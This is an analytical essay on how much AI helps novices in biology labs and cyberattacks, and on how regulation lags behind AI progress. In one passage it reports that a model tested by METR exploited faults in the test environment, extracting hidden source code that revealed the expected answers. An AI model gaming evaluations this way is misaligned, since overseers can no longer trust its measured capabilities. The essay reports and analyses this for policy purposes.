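The earlier example of 10,000 capable people and a yearly risk of 9.5% gives a rough idea of what such a factor means. Multiplying the number of people by 1.4 raises the risk to about 13%, and multiplying it by 2.62 raises it to about 23%. These increases would be serious, but far smaller than the jump to millions of capable people that Persson and Savulescu feared. The calculation also overstates the risk by assuming that anyone who succeeds in a well-stocked laboratory could cause a catastrophe. The participants did not have to buy equipment, obtain controlled materials, avoid attention or join the tasks into one continuous project.

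The trial also had less statistical power than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A regulator should therefore not cite it as proof that AI gives beginners no help, though it does make a very large effect from the models of mid-2025 unlikely.

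In the internet group, about one beginner in fifteen completed the core tasks after 156 hours in the laboratory with no teacher and no AI. So some of the risk from people without training exists whatever AI companies do.

### Why high test scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

Biologists call skills that are hard to put into words tacit knowledge. Examples include keeping a culture free of contamination and recognising unhealthy cells by eye. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

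Written tests also overstate how useful the models are in practice, because experts write the questions, using the right technical terms and including the facts that matter. A beginner may leave out a crucial detail and then fail to notice that the reply is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph for it to examine. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that existing tests tend to use images chosen for scientific papers, whereas daily laboratory work is full of failed experiments, ambiguous pictures and conflicting observations.

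A more worrying explanation is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice, which newer models could correct. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is a reanalysis by researchers at RAND and SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological catastrophes. The researchers read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with AI, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Part of that task is pure planning, because participants have to choose the right pieces and method before touching anything.

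Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 12 completed the task. Hong and colleagues counted 56 of the 60 as requesting the correct materials, but many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%. Using 56 instead would give 21% and exaggerate how often people with a workable plan failed at the bench.

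If all 60 had received correct advice and then done as well at the bench as the 29 who had the right plan, about 25 would have succeeded, roughly twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who arrived at the right plan may also have been more careful workers. Even among them, 17 out of 29 failed, so hands-on skill was a real obstacle, though a smaller one than the original figures implied. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

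Some of their colleagues, Jia, Bostock and Mak, go further. They argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on people's inexperience for protection. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But the other two core tasks were much harder than the organisers expected, so foundational skills may still be beyond most beginners.

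The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has also found stronger effects. AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This does not contradict the trial, because writing a workable plan is more like Zhang's computer tasks than like carrying out the plan. It also fits the reanalysis, in which better advice would have helped most with planning.

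Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models by December 2026, so the only evidence is forecasts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, to predict the 2025 result. The median forecast for the AI group was a 27% success rate, about five times the real figure. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 16%. After learning the result, the forecasters expected a success rate of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis appeared, and they may have corrected too far after overestimating AI the first time.

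The forecasters also estimated the chance that in 2028 human action, deliberate or accidental, would cause an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they saw the trial's result. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a new trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. They therefore judged that a fivefold increase in beginners' laboratory success would roughly double the risk. The risk rises much less than the success rate, which makes sense if skill is one obstacle among several and some of the risk comes from accidents by people who are already skilled.

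### Whether AI is producing new dangerous knowledge

Following an established method makes a known danger available to more people. Persson and Savulescu also feared weapons that do not exist yet. The evidence on that risk concerns what AI adds to the work of trained scientists.

The clearest case is the use of AI to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute made and tested 285 designs, of which 16 worked. Some reproduced faster than the natural virus they were based on. One contained a protein from a more distant relative, a change that human engineers had tried and failed to make work.

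eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, is unimpressed. The researchers gave the model extra training on close relatives of the virus they wanted, which eukaryote compares to training a language model on many copies of one famous poem, asking for something very like it, and then claiming to have built a machine that writes poetry. Chan and colleagues cite other work that places the designs within a narrow evolutionary neighbourhood of known viruses. They add that this does not remove the safety concern, since a slightly altered version of something harmful can be harmful as well.

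On either reading, this achievement is far from creating a new human disease. Chan and colleagues distinguish between predicting what a gene does, improving an existing sequence, designing a protein, producing a whole genome, building a living organism, and building a harmful one. A dangerous pathogen would need several further properties at once, including the ability to spread between people and to resist treatment. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen and experiments had confirmed it.

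Research also involves deciding what to try next, which AI does less well. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them to choose the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, with Astra taking five minutes per task and Opus 35. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and often needed only a one-sentence hint to show that they had the relevant knowledge. These are a company's own results from 20 tasks, and the criteria reward agreement with what the laboratory did, which may not always have been the best choice. A trained scientist who can supply the hint may get much more from these systems than a beginner.

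Robots could reduce the need for skilled hands. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), every AI agent tested outperformed the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks, including programming a laboratory robot. In three experiments, the robot then followed an AI-written program and assembled DNA. Chan and colleagues describe another system in which AI directed a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. Hong's novices had no such robots. Most people who might wish to do harm don't have them either, but they could get access to one through a company that runs experiments for paying customers. Checks on the customers of automated laboratories would then matter as much as checks on the customers of DNA suppliers.

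Researchers know least about how much AI helps the people who need the least help. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to gain mainly information, organised groups to turn information into practical capacity by pooling their skills, and states to gain relatively little because they can already do so much. Studies of beginners cannot test these predictions. In METR's account of the Active Site trial, one of the trial's organisers calls for work to begin on trials with experts, but acknowledges that they will be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, success at something new is hard to define, and a trial testing whether AI helps people invent weapons could produce a weapon.

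### Cyberattacks and research on AI itself

Attacking a computer system doesn't require cell cultures or manual skill. An attacker can also see the result of a test within seconds, while a biologist may wait for days. The large gains on computer tasks are therefore a better guide to cyberattacks than the weak results from the laboratory.

Governments have started to measure this with the same method. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial, commissioned by AISI, that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants attempted challenges that included finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, half with AI and half without. RAND separated the participants by skill, which matters because helping beginners cause minor trouble is a different problem from making competent hackers into experts. Modest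 effects will still be hard to detect in a trial of this size if few people succeed, as Active Site found.

UK AISI also tests models directly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of these tests across several fields, found that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. At that rate, performance on those measures would rise eightfold in two years. Successful attacks would not necessarily rise as much, because defenders use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, and attackers still have to find targets that have not been repaired.

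AI can also speed up the research that produces better AI. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Some worked with Anthropic's Fable 5 and others with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only months earlier. The people with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast. This gain is on top of any help the older model already gave.

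The figure comes from a single task that suits AI well, since the program's running time shows at once whether a change has worked. A whole research project speeds up by less. If AI made half of a project's work 1.8 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the project would finish only about 1.3 times as fast. Similarly, if planning takes a fifth of the time in a biology project and experiments take the rest, making planning instantaneous would make the project only 1.25 times as fast. AI will accelerate dangerous biology much more once it also shortens the experiments, which is another reason to watch the laboratory robots.

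### What drugs and brain stimulation do

The evidence that drugs make healthy people better at difficult thinking is much weaker than the name "smart drugs" suggests. *The impact of neuroscience on society*, a 2015 review, reports that amphetamine and methylphenidate (Ritalin) improve learning, mainly when people recall the material after a delay. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many trials) in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention or executive function (the ability to plan and control one's thinking).

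Research often requires people to search among a huge number of possibilities, and drugs taken to improve thinking may make people worse at this. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 adults methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had received what. The task was to fill a knapsack with the most valuable combination of objects without exceeding a weight limit. It is easy to understand but hard to solve, because the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of objects.

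People tried harder on the drugs. They spent more time on the problems and moved more objects in and out of the knapsack, although the increases for modafinil were too small to be statistically reliable. With methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they spent on the hardest with the placebo. But they were no more likely to find the best solution, the knapsacks they chose were worth slightly less on average, and each move added less value than it did with the placebo. Their first attempts were also more random, which suggests that the drugs made them persistent but less systematic.

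Participants whose moves were of above-average quality on the placebo tended to fall below average on a drug, while weaker performers tended to improve. If this holds outside the experiment, the drugs are a poor way to accelerate science, since research selects for people who are good at solving problems. But Bowman and colleagues tested single doses, on one kind of puzzle, in people who were not exhausted. A drug that keeps a tired chemist awake through a long experiment could still speed up the work, even if it didn't improve the chemist's reasoning.

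Devices have a similar drawback. Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current through the scalp to make parts of the brain more excitable, and people can buy the equipment or build it at home. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which stimulating one area helped people learn new numerical material but made it harder for them to use that material automatically. Stimulating another area did the reverse. A researcher needs both abilities, so a gain in one may not speed up the whole job. Brain implants might eventually do more, but they require surgery. Their human trials have mostly involved patients with paralysis or other serious conditions, so the trials offer no good evidence about what an implant would do for a healthy scientist.

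### What embryo selection could add

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually have several embryos to choose from. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, and a clinic can calculate one for each embryo. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a 2024 review, notes that IVF patients in some countries can already have embryos screened this way for diseases such as diabetes and schizophrenia. The same method could in principle rank embryos by predicted intelligence.

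The gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score depends on two quantities. One is how far the best of n embryos stands above the average, which follows from the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The best of two random draws lies on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of a hundred 2.51. The other is how widely the predicted scores vary among siblings. The expected gain is the product:

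expected gain = (expected best of n draws) × (standard deviation of predicted scores among siblings)

Siblings share much of their ancestry, so the variance of their scores is about half that in the whole population. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a score explains a fraction r² of the differences in IQ between people, the spread of predictions among siblings is therefore about 15 × √(r²/2) points. A weak score with an r² of 5% gives a spread of 2.4 points, and a very powerful one with an r² of 50% gives 7.5. Both values are illustrations, and they lead to very different expectations:

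| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain, weak score (r² = 5%) | Expected gain, very powerful score (r² = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 3.7 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 18.8 points |

Optimistic and pessimistic accounts of embryo selection can thus use the same formula and differ almost only on how good the scores are. Going from ten embryos to a hundred raises the gain by only about 60%, and an ordinary IVF cycle produces far fewer than a hundred.

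Real gains are likely to be smaller than the table shows. Part of a score's predictive power can come from differences in upbringing between families, which do not help to rank siblings. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* warns that scores predict poorly for individuals and work best in populations that resemble the people in the original genetic studies. If the chosen embryo fails to implant, the parents have to use the next one. Even for disease, Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, found that the benefit depends on the rule parents use to choose an embryo. Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), in *What's the use?*, a commentary on that work, conclude that screening for traits that depend on many genes has few benefits.

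A small change in average IQ has a larger effect at the extremes. If every child in a generation gained 2.8 points and the spread stayed the same, the share with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 0.14% to 0.24%. Persson and Savulescu could reasonably argue that these people are the most likely to make new discoveries, good and bad. But the effect is smaller if fewer families take part. If one child in a hundred came from a selected embryo, the number above 145 would increase by less than 1%.

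### Decades against months

No known biomedical enhancement both works quickly and has a large effect. If parents select an embryo at the end of 2026, the child will be born in 2027 and could finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s. Better polygenic scores will not shorten that wait, because each improvement benefits only the embryos selected after it. Drugs act within hours, and a government could face millions of new users within a few years, but existing drugs appear to do little for difficult reasoning.

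AI changes much faster than either. METR counts four frontier models released while the Active Site trial was running. Participants who began with one set of models in June received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. By the time the results came out the following February, the models they described were already out of date. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, although it cost only $1.9 million, less than one of the better-known written tests of AI in biology.

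METR's author therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using quicker written tests in between. If a trial found a dangerous level of uplift, companies could tighten their safeguards. The author recommends building these safeguards beforehand because the filters that block dangerous biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. The proposal works only if a company can still change the model after release, so it does not suit open-weight models.

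## Why rules fall behind technology, and by how much

The pacing problem extends beyond AI, since technology in general tends to change faster than the laws and agencies that govern it. Marchant (2011) argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that the gap was growing because technology was accelerating while law was, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures were often deadlocked, agencies struggled to revise old rules, and courts took years. This left some problems under obsolete rules and others without any meaningful rules.

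Faster lawmaking would not be enough, because lawmakers also have to know what to prohibit. David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and scholars now call it the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge put it (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, control gets harder because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to the technology, and those who benefit from it resist changes. Late control of an open-weight model is impossible because nobody can recall the copies.

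Collingridge's main remedy was to choose technologies that people can correct if they turn out badly, and to keep alternatives available. A model that runs only on its developer's computers fits this advice well. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones, because depending on large, specialised installations makes it hard to change course. This second preference is poorly suited to dangerous knowledge, because many small AI developers would be harder to supervise than a few large ones, and a mistake by any of them could be irreversible.

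### Three delays, and the EU's AI Act

Before a rule can prevent a harm, somebody has to notice the danger, lawmakers have to agree on what to do, and companies have to start complying. Each step causes its own delay, and each delay has a different remedy. For example, better testing helps people notice a danger sooner, but it doesn't help a deadlocked parliament agree on a response.

Regulators are slow to notice risks partly because developers know more than they do. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) says that many regulators lack the expertise to examine AI models, and that most rules appear only after significant harm. Even a deliberate search for risks can give an answer too late, as the Active Site trial did for the models it tested.

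The European Union's AI Act shows how long the other two steps can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Currie and colleagues, ChatGPT's rapid spread led the EU to speed up negotiations and address foundation models, general models that companies build other products on. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

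| Stage | Date | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 40 |
| Main high-risk duties, original date | August 2026 | 64 |
| Main high-risk duties, new date | December 2027 | 80 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, original date | August 2027 | 76 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, new date | August 2028 | 88 |

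Agreeing on the law took 40 months, and companies will have had another 40 before the main duties for high-risk systems apply. A faster parliament could therefore have removed at most half of the delay.

The EU has moved faster on catastrophic risk than these dates suggest. The high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants or helps with border control, and has little to do with weapons. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk, followed that August. Governments can also be late with policies that don't need a legislature's approval, as the US government was with its policy on screening DNA orders.

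A regulator that already has the necessary powers can act much faster. Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns within months of its release because it could use existing privacy law instead of waiting for the AI Act.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

Comparing these delays with progress in AI requires a measure of progress that covers several years, and the best known is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records their times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, fits a curve that relates success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon therefore describes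 how difficult the work is, and an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time horizon estimates for successive models. GPT-4, released in March 2023 while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, had a horizon of four minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in less than three years, on tasks that mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

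*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have grown faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart before its November 2026 update. The research organisation Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It linked the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but could not determine the exact rate.

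If growth stays steady, the effect of a delay is easy to calculate:

growth during the delay = 2^(length of delay ÷ doubling time)

Over a 15-month delay, the horizon grows by a factor of about 13 if it doubles every four months (3.75 doublings), but by about 4.4 if it doubles every seven months (2.1 doublings). The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and METR's measurements are least reliable for the most capable models.

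METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks behind its current chart. When it enlarged the collection in January 2026, it reported that only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. If a model solves most of these long tasks, its horizon is beyond the range they can measure. For Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval runs from 5 hours to 66. If o1's horizon was exactly 40 minutes, the horizon could have doubled anywhere from every 4.8 months to every 2.1 months between the two models.

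Correcting some errors in measurements of AI capability would give a parliament that needs years to act almost no extra time. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human completion times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. If horizons double every four months, they would make up a 30% reduction in about two months and a 60% reduction in a little over five.

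Cheating is a bigger problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. A rule that takes effect at a particular time horizon would be hard to apply to such a model.

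METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures released by OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at real tasks inside each company. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The gap exists partly because METR times people who are new to a task, and a company's own specialists are much quicker. A constant gap of this size would put performance on real work about 20 months behind the benchmark if horizons double every four months. Naam argues that performance on real work is also improving more slowly, in which case the lag would keep growing.

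METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that models were still weaker on tasks where success depends on judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

Progress could also speed up again. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR review of Anthropic's internal data, which concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and thought that AI's help with research explained most of the increase. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful before the review was made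 public, and Naam cites two economists who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration. Building a law around any of these rates would be rash.

Risk depends on which harmful jobs a model can do and what else those jobs require, so a 13-fold increase in the horizon does not mean 13 times as much risk. Suppose a dangerous piece of computer work takes an expert 20 hours. A rise in the 50% horizon from 2 hours to 26 brings that work within reach, but a rise from 1 hour to 13, which is also 13-fold, does not. The need for physical skills can be another obstacle. METR reports that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

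### When a slow rule is good enough

A regulator doesn't have to match every improvement in a technology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes slow responses from a widening gap in control. It defines the gap as the difference between the important things AI systems can do and society's capacity to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. If developers change their systems every four months and a regulator needs a year to respond, the regulator is lagging, but the gap need not grow. Existing restrictions may already cover the change, or the developer may postpone deployment until new restrictions are ready.

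Regulators can work out in advance which rules will become outdated by asking what each one assumes people cannot do. A rule that dangerous pathogens must be kept locked up does not need rewriting when an AI model gets better at explaining how to grow a virus, because the lock still works. A system that relied on outsiders being unable to understand the instructions would lose protection with every better model. Screening DNA orders is somewhere in between. It works well against a beginner who orders a known sequence, but may need updating when AI can produce a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing on the screening list.

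Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a constant gap between capability and control can still be unsafe if the safeguards were inadequate to begin with. They also admit that nobody has a common scale for measuring the two, so nobody can use METR's doubling times to show that the gap is doubling too.

### The case for waiting

Some critics of early regulation accept that law is slow but see no reason to hurry it. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) applies the financial concept of a real option. When a company can invest now or later, keeping the choice open has value because the company may learn something in the meantime. Likewise, a regulator who waits can write a better rule. Rinehart adds that law would still apply to AI during the wait, since the US government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that bear on it, along with powers to protect consumers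 and recall products.

Bad rules also tend to last. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) gives the example of California's flammability rule for furniture fabrics, which in effect became a national standard. Manufacturers met it with flame-retardant chemicals that may be toxic, and people understood the health risks only later. Once a law exists, companies arrange their business around it and then have a reason to keep it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that large companies cope with such laws better than small ones. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there.

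Dickinson would leave most problems to general law on fraud, negligence and defective products, which judges can extend to new cases. This works well when an AI product defames someone or a driverless car hits a cyclist, because a court can award damages and others learn from the judgment. An engineered pandemic is harder to handle this way because no company could pay for the damage, the attacker might be dead, and a precedent would not help the victims. Dickinson and Frazier would allow targeted, temporary statutes where AI creates new risks to whole systems, so on this subject they are closer to supporters of regulation than their general argument suggests.

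A small calculation shows how much depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Suppose a rule costs society 10 units a year and completely prevents a harm that would otherwise cost 50 units a year. There is a 10% chance that the harm is real, and everyone will know after one year. Over 40 years, without discounting future costs, the expected costs are:

| Policy | Harm stops once a rule exists | Harm continues whatever anyone does later |
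|---|---|---|
| Wait a year, then regulate if it would help | 44 | 200 |
| Regulate now, repeal after a year if the harm is not real | 49 | 49 |
| Regulate now with a rule nobody can repeal | 400 | 400 |

Rinehart is right about the first column, where waiting leads to a slightly smaller loss. When the harm is irreversible, the loss from waiting is about four times the loss from a rule that lawmakers can repeal. A permanent rule leads to the largest loss in both columns, so Dickinson and Frazier's worry about persistent laws applies even when the danger is serious. All the numbers are invented, and a much larger harm would justify even a permanent rule. Still, the case for acting early is much stronger if the rule is easy to repeal.

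The table also assumes that the regulator learns the truth after a year and can act on it at once. But the first clear evidence of a catastrophic risk might be the catastrophe itself. Rinehart says that for existential risks detection matters more than prevention, but detecting a danger helps only while someone can still act on it. And if lawmakers need nearly seven years, as the EU has for its high-risk duties, they cannot simply wait for evidence and then act.

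### Rules that are built to change

Adaptive regulation is meant to let lawmakers act early without making their mistakes permanent. They adopt a rule based on the evidence they have and decide at the same time how they will revise it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this as the default for new technologies, because regulators know little at first and the technology keeps changing.

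The simplest method is a planned review, in which the law requires someone to check by a set date whether the law is working. A sunset clause goes further and ends the rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Dickinson and Frazier also favour "sunrise" clauses, which delay a rule until the agency has the staff and tests to enforce it. They want the law to specify in advance who will conduct each review, what the reviewers will measure and which findings should lead to a change.

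The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is a good example of planned review that worked. It originally required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It required governments to reassess the controls at least every four years in light of new science, and let them tighten the schedule for chemicals already covered without each country ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996.

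This was easier than it would be for AI because few companies made CFCs, scientists could measure the ozone layer directly, and industry was developing substitutes. The ozone layer also changes slowly, so revising the controls every two or three years was fast enough. If AI horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 64-fold between reviews two years apart.

Lawmakers can instead delegate the details to an agency or standards body, which can update them without a new law. The EU tried this with the high-risk duties in its AI Act, but European standards bodies missed the deadline for the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. The Commission gave the missing standards as a reason for postponing the duties. Delegation had moved the delay from the parliament to the standards committees. An interim standard that applied automatically after a missed deadline would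 have given everyone a reason to finish, though it might have meant a clumsy rule for a year or two.

Sunset clauses have a similar weakness when the danger is catastrophic. They rely on lawmakers to renew rules that deserve it, but a deadlocked legislature may let a useful safeguard expire. For screening DNA orders or guarding pathogens, keeping the rule in force during a compulsory review seems safer than letting it expire automatically. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* also treats extreme risks separately. It recommends that regulators describe the worst cases and plan for them in advance, because the first event they could learn from might be a disaster.

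The fastest kind of adaptive rule gives a regulator a power in advance and specifies the evidence that will trigger it. For example, a law could require developers to build biological filters in advance, as METR advises, and to switch them on within days if a trial showed that AI had doubled beginners' odds of success in the laboratory. That would remove most of the time lawmakers spend agreeing on a response, but not the time spent noticing the danger. A badly chosen trigger might also never go off, and another trial like Active Site's would probably miss a doubling of the odds. To avoid this, the law could keep the filters on until a developer had shown that the effect was small. An inconclusive trial would then leave the public protected and give the developer a reason to pay for a better one.

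## Limiting the speed and choosing the direction of development

If lawmakers cannot keep up with a technology, they can try to slow it down. Slowing it delays its benefits as well as its dangers, so it needs a justification. Rinehart argued for delaying regulation on the grounds that waiting brings better information, and the same reasoning can support delaying the technology.

Suppose a technology is worth 100 with probability 0.95 and does irreversible damage of 1,000 with probability 0.05. Scaling it up now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 to society. If people would learn the truth by waiting one period, they could go ahead in the good case and drop the technology in the bad one. Counting the next period's benefits at 0.9 of today's, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 100 = 85.5. A firm that keeps all the gains but bears only a tenth of the damage faces different numbers:

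| Choice | Value to society | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Scale up now | 45 | 90 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 85.5 | 85.5 |

The firm goes ahead, and society is 40.5 worse off than if the firm had waited, even if nobody there is malicious or wrong about the odds. The firm would choose to wait if it bore more than 19% of the damage, so liability law could in principle limit the speed of development. But that works only if the firm can pay 190 in damages for a technology worth at most 100 to it.

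Waiting is useful in this example only because society might learn the truth in the meantime. If it could learn nothing, it would face the same gamble one period later, and the gamble would then be worth only 40.5. A 10% chance of learning the truth is enough to make up for the delay.

Sometimes a danger shows up only in use. Suppose gains and damage both grow in proportion to scale, and that running the technology at a tenth of full scale reveals by the next period whether the good case holds. The trial is worth 4.5. Expanding to the other nine-tenths only in the good case adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 95 = 76.95, for a total of 81.45, far more than the 45 from scaling up fully at once.

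Economists have studied how society learns about a technology's risks, both as time passes and through adoption. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns as time passes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes adoption in that model as gradual, whereas Joshua Gans's work on learning from adoption generally favours going faster. A regulator of AI has to deal with both kinds of learning, because some faults appear only when millions of people use a model and others only after researchers have had time to study it.

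### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a firm chooses in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good, so that society always gains from more of it, or bad, so that society always loses. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it escapes some of the harm or captures too much of the gain. The firm in the example, which bears a tenth of the damage, fits this description.

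An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the technology's scale in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. If ℓ is the scale the firm chooses in period t and L is the cap for that period, the firm's penalty is

0 if ℓ ≤ L, and infinite if ℓ > L

The regulator finds the right cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it ran the firm itself with only the information it has. In the first example, the cap would be zero in the first period. The regulator would then remove the cap if the technology turned out to be good and keep it at zero if not.

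Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule, including any tax, gives society a better worst-case result across everything the firm might know and every preference of the kind described. If the firm has no private information, the regulator can do no better than steer the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee a better result than that. Under the cap, a firm with private information can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower. Since the firm likes risk more than society does, any information that leads it to slow down is also a good reason for society to want it to.

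In the example, the cap has an advantage over a tax because it works whether or not the firm bears any of the damage, so the regulator does not need to know which is the case. A tax of 5 on scaling up immediately would make the original firm wait, because going ahead would then be worth 85 to it and waiting 85.5. But a firm that bore none of the damage would still get 90 from going ahead.

The second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that is both time-consistent and robust in the sense of the first theorem. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point at which some other rule would do at least as well in every case and better in some. The regulator therefore doesn't have to bind itself in advance, which is an advantage when the next legislature can repeal this one's commitments.

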